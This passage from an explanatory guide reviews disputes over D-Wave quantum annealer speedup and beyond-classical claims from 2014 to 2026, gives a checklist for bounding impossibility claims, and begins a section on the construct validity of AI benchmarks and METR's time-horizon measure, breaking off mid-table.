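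Moving the weak cluster from +1 to −1 lowers the energy of the pair by 0.96. A program that changes one variable at a time, such as simulated annealing, has to break links inside the cluster on the way, which raises the energy by at least 15.5 before it falls. To get over that barrier, simulated annealing has to accept a series of changes that raise the energy. A quantum annealer can switch all eight variables together and pass through the barrier, which is called tunnelling.

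Google linked many such pairs at random into instances with up to 945 variables. On the largest, the D-Wave 2X was about 180 million times faster than simulated annealing on one processor core. Simulated annealing needed about a billion runs to solve a typical instance, which would take roughly 109 days on one core at the speed Google assumed. D-Wave's annealing time was therefore around a twentieth of a second. Since the classical runs are independent, a million cores could share them and finish in about ten seconds. Google used millions of cores for several days to tune and run its classical programs.

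Denchev and colleagues wrote that the problem was "specifically engineered to cause the failure of SA" (simulated annealing). That is a reasonable way to test whether tunnelling helps a real machine, and Google showed that it does. But the problem wasn't drawn from the optimisation problems people have in practice.

The team also tried quantum Monte Carlo, a classical method that simulates a quantum annealer on an ordinary processor. D-Wave was again up to 100 million times faster, but this time, as the problems got larger, the two methods' running times rose at about the same rate.

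A constant gap of that size could still be very valuable. Denchev and colleagues argued that too much attention to scaling can mislead. They had used tests on an older D-Wave chip to predict a 10,000-fold speedup over simulated annealing at around 1,000 variables, but the new chip, which was colder and less noisy, achieved a speedup of more than 100 million. They therefore preferred to report ratios measured on the largest problems the machine could take.

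Scott Aaronson, interviewed for MIT News' *3Q*, objected that the test instances amounted to simulating the D-Wave machine itself. Hardware built at great expense for one task should beat a general-purpose chip at that task by a large constant factor. Anyone with a practical problem has to translate it to fit the chip's wiring, and the translation might eliminate the whole advantage.

The growing lead over simulated annealing needs a caveat too. The D-Wave 2X also had a minimum run time of 20 microseconds, and Google used it at every problem size. Daniel Lidar, one of the 2014 team, pointed out in Aaronson's *Google, D-Wave, and the case of the factor-10^8 speedup for WHAT?* that this made the machine's times seem to grow more slowly than they really did. Correcting for it would reduce the speedup to expect on larger problems, though Lidar didn't know by how much. He added that he wasn't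 criticising Google, whose paper stated the minimum run time openly.

### The program that beat the machine

Alex Selby's program, which had already beaten D-Wave on the 2013 problems, avoids Google's barrier by changing large groups of variables together instead of one at a time. A cluster of eight two-valued variables has only 256 arrangements, so a program that treats the cluster as one unit can pick the best arrangement.

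Denchev and colleagues discussed Selby's method and concluded that "one cannot claim a quantum speedup for D-Wave 2X". In the terms of the 2014 paper, Google had shown a limited speedup. Denchev and colleagues wrote in the main text that several classical programs solve most problems on this wiring "much faster" than the D-Wave 2X, but in the abstract they called the programs' times "comparable" to the machine's. Someone who read only the abstract would have thought the programs and the machine were about equally fast.

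Aaronson erred slightly in the other direction. He told MIT News that, according to Google's paper, Selby's program outperformed the machine "on all the instances they tested", but the paper's claim covered only "most instances" of problems with D-Wave's wiring. He had been more careful in his blog post, where he wrote that he gathered D-Wave's constant advantage vanished against Selby's program, but that the paper wasn't explicit about this.

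Google expected programs like Selby's to become ineffective on future annealers, where each qubit would have more connections and clusters would be harder to find. Selby disagreed with this prediction and with Google's explanation of why his program worked so well. Google had chosen simulated annealing as the standard rival because other methods need fine-tuning. Selby questioned this reasoning, since simulated annealing usually needs plenty of tuning too.

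Google turned to number partitioning for evidence that tunnelling might help with practical problems. The task is to split a list of numbers into two groups with sums as nearly equal as possible. Programs that imitate quantum annealing scaled better on it than simulated annealing did. Google didn't run this test on the D-Wave machine, because its hardware couldn't represent the problem. *A fidelity metric for quantum annealing* (2026) reports that studies of practical problems overwhelmingly find that current annealers are not yet competitive with existing heuristics. One reason it gives is that practical instances often have extra structure, which specialised programs can exploit. Random or specially built instances may lack this structure.

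### What the headlines kept

Aaronson wrote that Google's paper "explains the caveats as clearly as one could ask". The company's blog post, *When can Quantum Annealing win?* (Neven, 2015), gave the 100-million figure near the top and said the comparison was with simulated annealing on a single core. Neven, who led the Google team, mentioned only in the last paragraph that other algorithms could still solve the same problems faster than the machine. He left out the paper's sentence about not claiming a quantum speedup, and ended with optimism that the gains would carry over to "commercially relevant problems".

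The Independent's headline called the computer "100 million times faster than a PC". Near the end of the article, *Google announces success with experimental quantum computer*, Bolton (2015) explained that Google had chosen a problem that was easy for the D-Wave, and that some ordinary algorithms were faster. But he quoted Neven as writing that "those methods will soon become ineffective". Neven had written that "we expect" this to happen because the next generation of annealers would have denser wiring, and he had not written "soon".

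Other outlets left out more of these details. Silicon Republic's headline, *Google quantum computer is now 100m times faster than yours*, omitted both the problem class and the baseline. Engadget's *Google* report named the two classical methods that were slower than the machine but not the ones that beat it. A Washington Post article, republished as The Tico Times' *Why Google’s new quantum computer could launch an artificial intelligence arms race*, widened the baseline to "any of today's machines" and the problem class to delivery fleets, air traffic and code-breaking, though it reported a complaint that the ordinary computer had to compete under Google's "house rules". It also suggested that the machine could take seconds to finish a calculation that would take a digital computer 10,000 years. Even if the speedup of 100 million applied, that calculation would take 53 minutes.

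Lack of space doesn't explain these omissions. In only a few sentences, Science News' *Google’s quantum computer speeds up, but practical use is unclear* limits the claim to "some problems" and to an Intel processor "running a particular kind of algorithm", and says that the advantage disappears on many other problems or against optimised programs. Popular Science's *Is Multi-Millionfold Speedup Proof That Google Is Really Quantum Computing?* compared the test to a mathematics contest between a physicist and a literary critic. Winning wouldn't show that the physicist was smarter overall or that she could beat a mathematician. Even a careful report could understate a caveat. In *Commercial quantum computer works, sort of*, Johnston cited Aaronson as saying that a classical algorithm was "just as fast" as the D-Wave 2X, when Aaronson had written that such algorithms outperformed it.

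### A scaling advantage for approximate answers

After Google's test, researchers still lacked a scaling result free of the fixed run-time error. Albash and Lidar provided one in *Demonstration of a scaling advantage for a quantum annealer over simulated annealing* (2017) by finding instances where they could verify the best run length. On these instances, D-Wave's machine scaled better than simulated annealing, with 95% confidence over the sizes they could test. But a classical simulation of quantum annealing scaled best of all the annealing methods, so they found no evidence of a quantum speedup.

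Lidar's next claim used a stronger baseline and an easier task. In *Scaling Advantage in Approximate Optimization with Quantum Annealing*, Munoz Bauza and Lidar (2024) accepted any answer close enough to the best one. Their measure, time-to-epsilon, is the time to solution with this looser definition of success. If the lowest possible energy is −1,000, a 1% gap means any answer at −990 or below counts. *Physical Review Letters* published the work in April 2025.

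The instances were again random problems designed to fit the chip, this time a D-Wave Advantage. Each J took one of four finely graded values, with either a plus or a minus sign. To suppress errors, the team stored every variable in three qubits, tied them to a fourth and took a majority vote. With this encoding, problem sizes ranged from 142 to 1,322 variables, with 125 instances at each size. The baseline was PT-ICM, a classical heuristic that searches at many temperatures at once and can flip whole groups of variables together. Munoz Bauza and Lidar described it as the best general-purpose heuristic available for such problems.

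They also dealt with the two scaling errors from 2014. They looked for the best run length at each size, and fitted their curves only to sizes where they were confident that the best length exceeded the machine's minimum of half a microsecond. They adjusted the times for the unused part of the chip as well. The curves modelled time as a power of the problem size, N^α, where a lower α means better scaling.

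| Allowed gap | Method | α | Increase in time when size doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Annealer with error suppression | 1.69 ± 0.12 | 3.2 times |
| 1% | PT-ICM | 1.93 ± 0.03 | 3.8 times |
| 1.25% | Annealer with error suppression | 1.15 ± 0.22 | 2.2 times |
| 1.25% | Annealer without error suppression | 1.76 ± 0.06 | 3.4 times |
| 1.25% | PT-ICM | 1.87 ± 0.02 | 3.7 times |

At a 1% gap, the difference in α would increase the annealer's speedup by only about 1.7 times between the smallest problems and the largest. The difference in α is bigger at 1.25%, but the fit for the error-suppressed annealer at that gap uses only three problem sizes. For gaps well below 1%, PT-ICM scaled better.

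The times leave out programming and readout. Readout could take 200 microseconds per sample, while annealing runs took 0.5 to 27 microseconds. Munoz Bauza and Lidar excluded readout because it varies between generations of hardware and obscures the scaling they wanted to measure. Without readout, the annealer was about 10,000 times faster than PT-ICM in absolute terms. They chose not to emphasize this figure because a faster classical processor would reduce it.

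Their paper also gives an example of why α alone doesn't decide which method is faster. A simple classical algorithm cuts the problem into patches, solves each one and joins the answers. In theory its running time grows in proportion to problem size, so its α is 1, better than any in the table. But to get within about 1% of the best answer, each patch would need sides about 400 variables long, and the estimated running time includes a constant factor of about 10¹²⁰.

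The result supports a claim about sparse, two-dimensional random problems with finely graded links. When an error of at least 1% was acceptable and only annealing time counted, the annealer's time grew more slowly than PT-ICM's. Munoz Bauza and Lidar said this scaling advantage didn't make exact answers easy for an annealer or extend to all problems of this general type. They named densely connected problems with smaller gaps as the next challenge.

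USC's 2025 press release, *Quantum computer outperforms supercomputers in approximate optimization tasks*, opened with the claim that a quantum computer "can solve optimization problems faster than classical supercomputers". The baseline was one program for ordinary processors, PT-ICM, and the main finding was about how run time grew with problem size rather than about absolute speed. The release included the program's name, the type of problem and the 1% threshold further down. Earth.com ran the story under the headline *Quantum computer defeats a supercomputer in a very crucial task*.

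### Replies to the 2025 result

A month after publication, Pawłowski, Tarasiuk and colleagues (2026) submitted a reply, *Toward quantum scaling advantage in approximate optimization*, which *Physical Review Applied* published in July 2026. They downloaded the same instances and ran a different classical heuristic, simulated bifurcation, on a graphics processor. This method treats the variables as moving particles that a gradually changing force pushes towards +1 or −1. With all overheads included, it scaled about as well as the annealer or better for gaps up to about 1%. When they counted only computing time, the closest equivalent to annealing time, it did so at all four gaps they tested, up to 1.25%.

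This removes the grounds for calling the 2025 result a speedup over the best available method. The advantage over PT-ICM remains, and the reply reuses the measurements behind it without disputing them. By the 2014 definitions, the result is now a potential quantum speedup rather than a quantum speedup. Pawłowski and colleagues overstate their case when they promise to explain why the reported advantage "cannot hold", because it does hold against the baseline that Munoz Bauza and Lidar named.

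The reply also argues that problems with up to 1,322 variables are too small to reveal long-run scaling, because the fitted α depends heavily on which overheads the researchers count. The group therefore ran its own method on problems with up to 38,320 variables, where the choice of overheads made almost no difference to α. No existing annealer can handle problems that large, so these runs set a target for future machines but don't show how an annealer would scale. *Simulated Bifurcation Quantum Annealing* (2026) likewise calls time-to-epsilon a "problematic metric" that takes great care and a lot of computing to measure reliably.

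Both sides have commercial ties. Three of the five Polish researchers have posts at the company Quantumz.io, and Munoz Bauza has since joined D-Wave. Munoz Bauza still described PT-ICM as the "top classical heuristic algorithm" in the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, *Scaling Advantage in Approximate Optimization with Quantum Annealing*.

Pawłowski and colleagues found a problem class on which an annealer might still have an advantage. On three-dimensional problems, D-Wave's machine scaled better than simulated bifurcation at gaps of 1% or less if they counted only the annealing time. Once they added programming and readout, the machine's total time hardly changed with problem size. This overhead is so much larger than the annealing time that it hides any growth, much as an overlong run does on a small problem, so the flat total doesn't show good scaling.

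In November 2026, *When Do Quantum Correlations Matter for Quantum Annealing?* compared D-Wave's machine with a simulated version without quantum correlations between its variables, also on a three-dimensional problem. As the runs got longer, the remaining error shrank at almost the same rate in both, so the study found no clear scaling advantage for the real machine. But "scaling" here refers to the length of the run on a single instance with 678 variables, so the comparison doesn't test whether an annealer's lead would grow with the size of the problem.

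## Check a claim that no ordinary computer can do it: the dispute of 2025 and 2026

A claim that no ordinary computer can do a task is harder to check and support than a speedup over a named method, because it covers every program that anyone has written or may write later. A mathematical proof could rule out all of them, but D-Wave's best-known claim of this kind doesn't rest on one. Its researchers tried the best methods they knew, showed that these failed or would take too long, and inferred that ordinary computers couldn't do the task. Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Advantage*, point out that finding the best classical algorithm for a quantum problem is often an open research question.

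One working program refutes the claim if it does the same task. D-Wave and its critics have argued about that condition since March 2025, when *Science* published *Beyond-classical computation in quantum simulation*. King, Nocera and colleagues (2024) had released the work as a preprint a year earlier under a bolder title, *Computational supremacy in quantum simulation*.

### What the machine did

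The earlier disputes were about finding the lowest-energy arrangement of a set of variables. This time D-Wave used the annealer as a model of a magnet, with each qubit representing a spin, one of the tiny magnets inside a material. As the qubits leave their superposition and the random links between them begin to dominate, the system goes through a phase transition, a change in its collective behaviour like water freezing. It becomes a spin glass, in which the spins form a disordered pattern because no arrangement can satisfy all the links at once.

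King and colleagues drove the system through the transition in 7 to 40 nanoseconds, too fast for it to settle, and recorded the arrangements it ended up in. The task was to produce arrangements with the probabilities predicted by the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics.

They used four layouts:

- **Square:** a flat grid rolled into a cylinder, with up to 324 qubits.
- **Cubic:** a three-dimensional grid in which each point is a pair of strongly linked qubits, with up to 432 qubits.
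- **Diamond:** the arrangement of carbon atoms in a diamond, with up to 567 qubits.
- **Biclique:** two groups of points, with every point in one group linked to every point in the other. Each point is again a pair, and there were up to 96 qubits.

The link strengths were finely graded between −1 and 1 in one set of problems and were all either +1 or −1 in the other. The second set has stronger links on average, so correlations spread faster, which makes that set harder for some classical methods.

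The main measure compares correlations. The correlation cᵢⱼ of two variables is the average of sᵢsⱼ over many runs. It is 1 if they always agree, −1 if they always differ and 0 if they are unrelated. If c̃ᵢⱼ is the true value, the correlation error is

ε = √[ Σ(cᵢⱼ − c̃ᵢⱼ)² / Σc̃ᵢⱼ² ]

Suppose two pairs of qubits have true correlations of 0.6 and 0.8, and the machine gives 0.63 and 0.76. The top of the fraction is 0.03² + 0.04² = 0.0025 and the bottom is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so the error is √0.0025 = 0.05, or 5%.

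The true values came from a very thorough classical simulation, so they are known only for systems of a few dozen qubits. For larger systems, King and colleagues relied on an indirect check. Theory predicts that results for systems of different widths will fall on one curve if the run times are rescaled by the width raised to a certain power, μ. The machine's results fit this prediction, with values of μ that agreed with earlier estimates for these layouts. The curve plots the Binder cumulant, which depends on correlations among four variables at a time. This is good evidence that the machine follows the right physics at large sizes, though it can't confirm each correlation.

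### Where "nearly a million years" came from

An exact description of 64 qubits takes 2⁶⁴ numbers, or about 18 billion billion. A tensor network compresses that description by storing a small table of numbers for each qubit and linking the tables together. The width of the links, called the bond dimension χ, limits how much entanglement (quantum correlation) the network can represent. The best-understood kind, the matrix product state, links the tables in a single row. For N qubits, its memory use grows as Nχ² and its running time as Nχ³, so doubling χ makes the calculation take eight times as long.

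For each small system, King and colleagues found the bond dimension at which a matrix product state matched the D-Wave machine's error. On one 36-qubit square lattice it was about 64. They plotted the logarithm of the bond dimension against the area of a cut dividing the system in two, and the points lay roughly on a straight line, as theory predicts. They extended the line to the largest systems and estimated how long the Frontier supercomputer would take, assuming the work could be split perfectly among its processors. The preprint gave "millions of years" for each problem. By D-Wave's account, the version in *Science* says nearly a million. The calculation would also need more memory than Frontier's 700 petabytes of storage and more electricity than the world uses in a year.

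The assumption about Frontier favors the classical side, but the figure still covers only one method, extrapolated from dozens of qubits to hundreds. According to the preprint, the line for diamond lattices at 7 nanoseconds passed through only two points. King and colleagues also tried tensor networks shaped like the lattice and a method that represents the quantum state with a neural network. Neither worked well even on modest square lattices, so they had no reliable trend to extend and left both out of the estimate.

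The claim then widens between two consecutive sentences of the preprint's abstract. The first is that "no known approach" can match the annealer's accuracy in a reasonable time, which covers only the methods known in 2024. The next is that annealers can answer practical questions "that classical computers cannot", which covers all classical methods, including those not yet discovered.

A known method can also fail a test because of how the test was run. Krinitsin, Alert and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Beyond-classical computation in quantum simulation"*, repeated one of the neural-network tests. The original team had estimated each correlation from a million samples, which leaves random noise of about 1/√1,000,000, or 0.001. After a very short run, the true correlations between distant qubits are smaller than that, so the noise hides them and adds to the method's apparent error. After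 7 nanoseconds the correlations are larger, but successive samples resemble one another. After allowing for both the noise and this similarity, they found that the neural network had a lower error than the D-Wave machine on a 64-qubit square lattice. The machine's figure also came from a million samples, so part of its error may be noise too. Krinitsin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one set of random links on the simplest layout.

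The title in *Science* confines the claim to "quantum simulation". In its March 2025 press release, D-Wave said that the machine had shown supremacy on a "useful, real-world problem". That description has some basis, since according to the preprint the square, cubic and diamond layouts occur in real materials and bicliques have applications in generative AI. But the links were random, so the simulations didn't model any particular material. D-Wave's researchers later explained that they had picked these layouts because published values of μ allowed them to check the large results. That is a sound scientific reason, but it doesn't show that anyone needed the answers.

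### Tensor networks with belief propagation

A matrix product state arranges qubits in a row, so neighbours in a three-dimensional lattice can be far apart in the row, and every link between them has to carry their correlation. In *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks*, Tindall, Mello and colleagues (2025) gave the network the same shape as the lattice. King and colleagues had already tried that shape, but calculating anything accurately from such a network takes a great deal of computation because of its loops.

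Tindall and colleagues avoided this problem by using belief propagation. For each link, their program calculates a small summary of the network on the far side. It keeps recalculating the summaries from one another until they stop changing. The result is exact for a network without loops and approximate otherwise. Because the method needs so little computation, the program could use links wide enough to represent the growing entanglement. The team used more computationally demanding methods only at the end, when they measured the correlations. In three dimensions, this meant adding corrections for the shortest loops.

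On a 64-qubit square lattice, the error was lower than the D-Wave machine's, even for runs of 20 nanoseconds. It was also noticeably lower on diamond lattices small enough to check, and about the same on cubic lattices of 36 and 54 qubits. For a fixed run time and fixed settings, the computing time grew only in proportion to the number of qubits. The team used ordinary processors and a single workstation graphics card.

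*Science* published a revised version in May 2026 with diamond lattices of up to 900 qubits. No reference answer exists at that size, so Tindall and colleagues tracked internal signs of error, such as how much information the program discarded at each step. These signs levelled off at around 100 qubits. They also showed that on one 192-qubit lattice, two versions of the calculation, one more detailed than the other, differed by only about 2%.

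They then repeated the large-scale check with the single curve. On square lattices they fitted μ and got about 2.75, consistent with earlier estimates. On diamond lattices they took μ = 2.85 from earlier work and fitted only a second number, so the result is consistent with the known exponent but isn't an independent measurement of it. The paper's introduction omits this distinction and says that the simulations on both layouts allowed the team to "extract" the exponents.

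### Variational Monte Carlo

The second approach, time-dependent variational Monte Carlo, starts with a formula for the quantum state that contains many adjustable numbers. At each small time step, a program draws sample arrangements from the formula and adjusts the numbers so that the state follows the Schrödinger equation as closely as possible. Growing entanglement doesn't limit this method the way it limits a tensor network, but the formula has to be flexible enough to describe the state, and the samples have to be good.

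Mauron and Carleo (2025), in *Challenging the Quantum Advantage Frontier with Large-Scale Classical Simulations of Annealing Dynamics*, used a formula with terms for pairs of spins and groups of four. They simulated 7 nanoseconds of annealing on diamond lattices of up to 128 spins, which took a few days on up to four graphics processors (GPUs), and reported average errors below 7%. They measured the error by direct comparison only for lattices of up to about 50 spins. For larger lattices, they estimated it from an internal measure that had risen with the error on the smaller ones.

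Mauron and Carleo also extrapolated that, with all of Frontier's GPUs, their method would need a few hours for the largest diamond lattice in D-Wave's experiment, while a matrix product state would need 10³⁵ years. D-Wave had published no such figure for 7-nanosecond runs, because its researchers thought the correlations in those runs were so short-ranged that other methods might simulate them. If that extrapolation is right, a task that would take one method 10³⁵ years can take another a few hours. Mauron and Carleo acknowledged that the D-Wave machine was still faster overall for anyone willing to accept less accuracy.

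*Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo* (Wiersema, September 2026) extended the approach to all four layouts. Wiersema was the fifth author on D-Wave's original paper and now works at the Flatiron Institute in New York, as Tindall does. In the new paper, Wiersema thanks people on both sides of the dispute for discussions or comments, and Krinitsin and Markus Schmitt for finding a flaw in an earlier version of the simulations.

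Wiersema's formula has a setting that makes it more flexible but requires more computing. With this setting high enough, the simulations came close to the machine's accuracy for runs of 7 and 20 nanoseconds, except on the larger cubic systems, where a more flexible formula didn't reliably reduce the error. The target was an error below 5% on systems of up to 64 qubits for which reference answers existed.

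Two larger runs had no reference answer. On a 72-qubit biclique, the simulation differed from the D-Wave machine by about 7.6%, and some of that difference is the machine's error. The other run, on a 128-qubit diamond lattice, lasted 20 nanoseconds according to the main text but 7 according to the appendix. Anyone citing that run needs to know which is right, because the longer run is much harder to simulate.

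Wiersema reports that these simulations took hundreds of GPU-hours, while the annealer gets the same results "in seconds". (At the minimum rate in the 2024 preprint, 1,000 samples a second, a million samples would take about 17 minutes.) The single problem that needed the most GPU time, on a square lattice, occupied eight high-end GPUs for about 109 hours. The work in the slowest step grows as the sixth power of the number of qubits, so going from 64 to 567 would multiply it by almost half a million. Wiersema calls the largest and most challenging of D-Wave's problems "prohibitively expensive" for the present program, and writes that the findings "sharpen, rather than settle" the question of quantum advantage.

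### A simpler method for bicliques

Belief propagation is poorly suited to bicliques because they are full of short loops and its tables become enormous when every point has many links. *Truncated Wigner dynamics of biclique quantum spin glasses* (Sels, 2026) takes advantage of the dense links, since a spin under the combined pull of many others can be approximated as an ordinary rotating arrow. The program gives each arrow a partly random starting direction to imitate quantum uncertainty, computes the arrows' motion with classical equations, and averages the results over many runs.

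Sels, who had also worked on the belief-propagation paper, ran this for up to 40 nanoseconds, D-Wave's longest run time. The Binder cumulants for systems of up to 64 qubits gave μ ≈ 5.96, against a theoretical value of 6. For a simpler quantity, the average squared correlation, Sels went up to 256 qubits. Sels checked accuracy against exact results only up to 16 qubits. Over most run times, the approximate and exact values of that average had a correlation above 99% across problems, and the match improved as the systems grew. At the longest times, the match was a few percent worse.

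Sels's simulation has two limits. First, it used one qubit for each point instead of a pair, with Sels arguing that the pairs are a feature of D-Wave's hardware and would be easy to add. Second, the method reproduces overall statistics, while the other groups report a correlation error that compares every pair of qubits. Sels also draws a conclusion that goes well beyond bicliques, that the results, together with other work, "seriously constrain" the prospect of a practical quantum advantage in optimisation. A simulation of how a magnet behaves in 40 nanoseconds is weak support for that, since it doesn't measure how quickly any method finds good answers to an optimisation problem.

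### What each reply covered

The sizes in this table are the largest for which each group reported any result. A dash marks something that a reply didn't report.

| | D-Wave (2025) | Tindall and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) | Mauron and Carleo (March 2025) | Sels (June 2026) | Wiersema (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 324 qubits | 324 | — | — | 64 |
| Cubic, with pairs | 432 | 54 | — | — | 54 |
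| Diamond | 567 | 900 | 128 | — | 128 |
| Biclique | 96, with pairs | — | — | 256, without pairs | 72, with pairs |
| Run times (nanoseconds) | 7 to 40 | up to 20 | 7 | 4 to 40 | 7 and 20 |
| Links of +1 or −1 | yes | — | — | — | — |
| Correlations of two variables | yes | yes | yes | as an average only | yes |
| Correlations of four variables | yes | — | — | biclique only | — |
| Probabilities of whole arrangements | checked at small sizes | — | — | — | — |
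| Exponent μ | all four layouts | fitted for square, assumed for diamond | — | fitted for biclique | — |

No group did everything listed in its column at once. For example, Tindall and colleagues' 900-qubit lattices had run times of up to 15 nanoseconds, not 20. D-Wave also tested a fifth layout, a cubic lattice without pairs, which none of these replies covered.

### D-Wave's objections

In April 2025, D-Wave's researchers and their collaborators answered the first two replies. King, Nocera and colleagues (2025), in a comment on the belief-propagation paper, called it a significant improvement but said that it reproduced only a small part of their results, leaving out bicliques, the largest three-dimensional lattices, the longest run times, links of ±1, four-variable correlations and whole arrangements. They also pointed out that they had deliberately not claimed that square lattices were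 beyond classical computers. They said, fairly, that Mauron and Carleo's simulations covered only the sparsest layout at the shortest run time.

D-Wave set these conditions in its 2024 preprint, before the replies came out. A competing method had to match the machine on all the models with known answers and then reproduce the large-scale behaviour up to the largest sizes. But D-Wave wrote this demanding standard for its own claim. A program that works only on diamond lattices fails the standard, yet it still shows that ordinary computers can handle them.

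The comment includes an impossibility estimate of its own. Tindall and colleagues' program took 15.5 processor-seconds to calculate one correlation on a 50-qubit diamond lattice. A 567-qubit lattice has about 4.3 billion groups of four qubits, and D-Wave had averaged over 300 lattices. At 15.5 seconds per group, the total is

4.3 billion × 300 × 15.5 seconds ≈ 630,000 years

on one processor. King and colleagues conceded that faster ways of estimating the same quantity might exist, "for example based on sampling". The following year Sels did use sampling to estimate it, although for bicliques and with a different method.

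They also announced new runs on cubic lattices of up to 3,367 qubits. These runs strengthen D-Wave's case, but they are part of a later claim, and a reply to the *Science* paper only has to reach the sizes in that paper.

In August 2025 the company's researchers turned the usual test around. Nocera, Raymond and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating classical simulations with a quantum processor*, used the D-Wave machine to grade belief propagation. Tindall and colleagues had predicted that errors on cubic lattices would fall above 54 qubits, because the shortest loops would disappear. No reference answer was practical for a 128-qubit lattice at 20 nanoseconds, so Nocera and colleagues compared the classical results with the machine's and subtracted the machine's own expected error:

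classical error ≈ √[(difference between the two)² − (machine's error)²]

This assumes that the two sets of errors are unrelated and that the machine's error doesn't grow with size. They confirmed the first assumption on small systems, but had evidence for the second only from other cases. The second assumption hardly affects the answer where belief propagation is much less accurate than the machine. They found no sign of the predicted fall. With graded links at 20 nanoseconds the error stayed about level, and with links of ±1 it rose.

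Belief propagation also became less accurate as the runs got longer, especially with links of ±1. In the hardest cases, the loop corrections made it less accurate still. This is strong evidence that the method does not work everywhere. But Nocera and colleagues measured much of this failure on lattices of about 50 qubits, where an ordinary computer could still solve the problems using a matrix product state, which provided their reference answers.

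D-Wave repeated most of these objections in *D-Wave's Quantum Supremacy Result Stands*, a statement of 26 May 2026, shortly after the belief-propagation paper came out in *Science*. By then the complaint about size was out of date for diamond lattices. D-Wave acknowledged the new data in the statement, but overstated what the paper had done by crediting it with extracting μ in three dimensions. The company also said that bicliques and strongly linked cubic and diamond lattices "remain beyond the reach of current classical methods".

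Sels's paper on bicliques is dated 19 June, 24 days later. Together with Wiersema's, it answers part of the objection about bicliques. Sels covers the long run times and four-variable correlations but leaves out the pairs. Wiersema includes the pairs but only goes up to 72 qubits, 20 nanoseconds and two-variable correlations. Nothing in the table addresses the objection about links of ±1, which Wiersema names as an open question and expects may be harder.

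### "Overturns" and "stands"

The Simons Foundation, which includes the Flatiron Institute, used the word "overturns" in its headline about the belief-propagation paper. The word fits if D-Wave's claim is that ordinary computers can't simulate these magnets accurately at hundreds of qubits. The diamond results are a serious counterexample to that claim, at least for graded links and two-variable correlations, and they undercut the original paper's reason for setting aside lattice-shaped tensor networks. But the word is too broad for the whole experiment. The belief-propagation column has no entry for bicliques, links of ±1, four-variable correlations or whole arrangements, and its cubic lattices are an eighth the size of D-Wave's largest. The headline is also stronger than the paper, which describes its errors on cubic lattices only as "comparable" to the machine's.

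"Stands" has the opposite fault. None of the replies shows that D-Wave's measurements were wrong, and nobody in the table has reproduced the full experiment. But the original conclusion was about what classical computers can't do, and it has weakened for diamond lattices and, since the statement, for bicliques. D-Wave's researchers chose better words in April 2025, when they wrote that the classical advances "narrow the parameter space" in which the machine is ahead, a concession the 2026 headline left out.

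A dash in the table means only that a group didn't report a result. In its statement, D-Wave treats some of the gaps as tasks that classical methods can't do. For links of ±1, it has evidence that one method does badly. For the largest cubic lattices, it has the matrix-product-state extrapolation and tests suggesting that belief propagation won't improve with size. Critics who assume that the next program will fill every gap have even less evidence.

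### How to date and bound an impossibility claim

1. **Write down the whole task.** Include the layout, size, run time, kind of link, quantity measured and accuracy. "Simulating a magnet" is too vague for anyone to tell whether a reply has succeeded.
2. **Find the method behind the big number.** Look for the largest size at which the researchers ran it, and how many points support the trend. Put the method's name next to the number of years wherever it appears.
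3. **Look at why the other methods failed.** Some may have had too few samples, poor settings or too little computing time. If so, the failure says little about what the method can do.
4. **Date both sides.** Record when the researchers last compared the machine with rival programs, then search for replies and read their latest versions. The belief-propagation paper gained its large diamond lattices between the 2025 preprint and the 2026 publication. Check the replies' own references as well. Wiersema cites a 2026 paper by Naik, Sun and Heyl on three-dimensional systems of up to 1,000 qubits, which isn't in the table above.
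5. **Fill in a table and split the claim by row.** Ask the authors about any cell that seems empty. If a reply covers one row, withdraw the claim for that row and keep the others.
6. **Separate "impossible" from "slow".** Hundreds of GPU-hours are enough to refute a claim of impossibility. They still leave the annealer with a large speedup over that program, and a report can say so.

For the D-Wave experiment, the result might read: "By September 2026, ordinary computers had roughly matched the D-Wave machine's accuracy on two-variable correlations for small systems in all four layouts, with graded links and runs of up to 20 nanoseconds. They had also simulated larger diamond lattices than D-Wave's. Four classical studies published by then had not tested links of ±1 or cubic lattices of more than 54 qubits."

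## Check what an AI benchmark score stands for

Headlines about annealing results usually leave out the baseline or the problem class. Headlines about AI scores are more likely to name an ability that the test didn't measure. For example, a model answers most of the questions in a medical exam correctly, and a headline announces that AI can diagnose patients. The headline may be wrong even if the score is accurate, because an exam question supplies the relevant facts, which someone diagnosing a real patient has to pick out.

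Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its users say it measures. Psychologists needed the idea because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many of the benchmarks targeted abilities, such as reasoning, that their designers had not defined or had defined in a way that other researchers dispute. Only about 16% of the articles used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, which makes small leads hard to trust. A model that scores 82% on 500 questions could easily score three points higher or lower on another 500 of the same kind by luck alone.

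Borrowing questions from an existing test can also weaken the link between a benchmark score and the ability it is meant to represent. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can handle more difficult numbers.

Social scientists have two standard checks for what a test measures. Its scores should rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity), and follow scores on tests of different abilities less closely (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks. Readers can try a rough version by comparing a "reasoning" test with a general-knowledge test. If both rank the same models in the same order, with the same gaps, the reasoning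 test may not be measuring reasoning in particular.

### How METR's time horizon works

METR, a research nonprofit, reports AI performance in human working time, a familiar unit that makes its results unusually easy to quote but also easy to misread. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

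METR first hires skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people need one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4). When it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate. The model then attempts every task several times with the help of software tools, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

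p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fit gives h and β. The larger β is, the more steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 1/2 whatever β is, so h is the 50% time horizon.

This invented model made 80 attempts at tasks of each length:

| Human time | Passes out of 80 | Success rate on the curve (h = 1 hour, β = 1) |
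|---|---|---|
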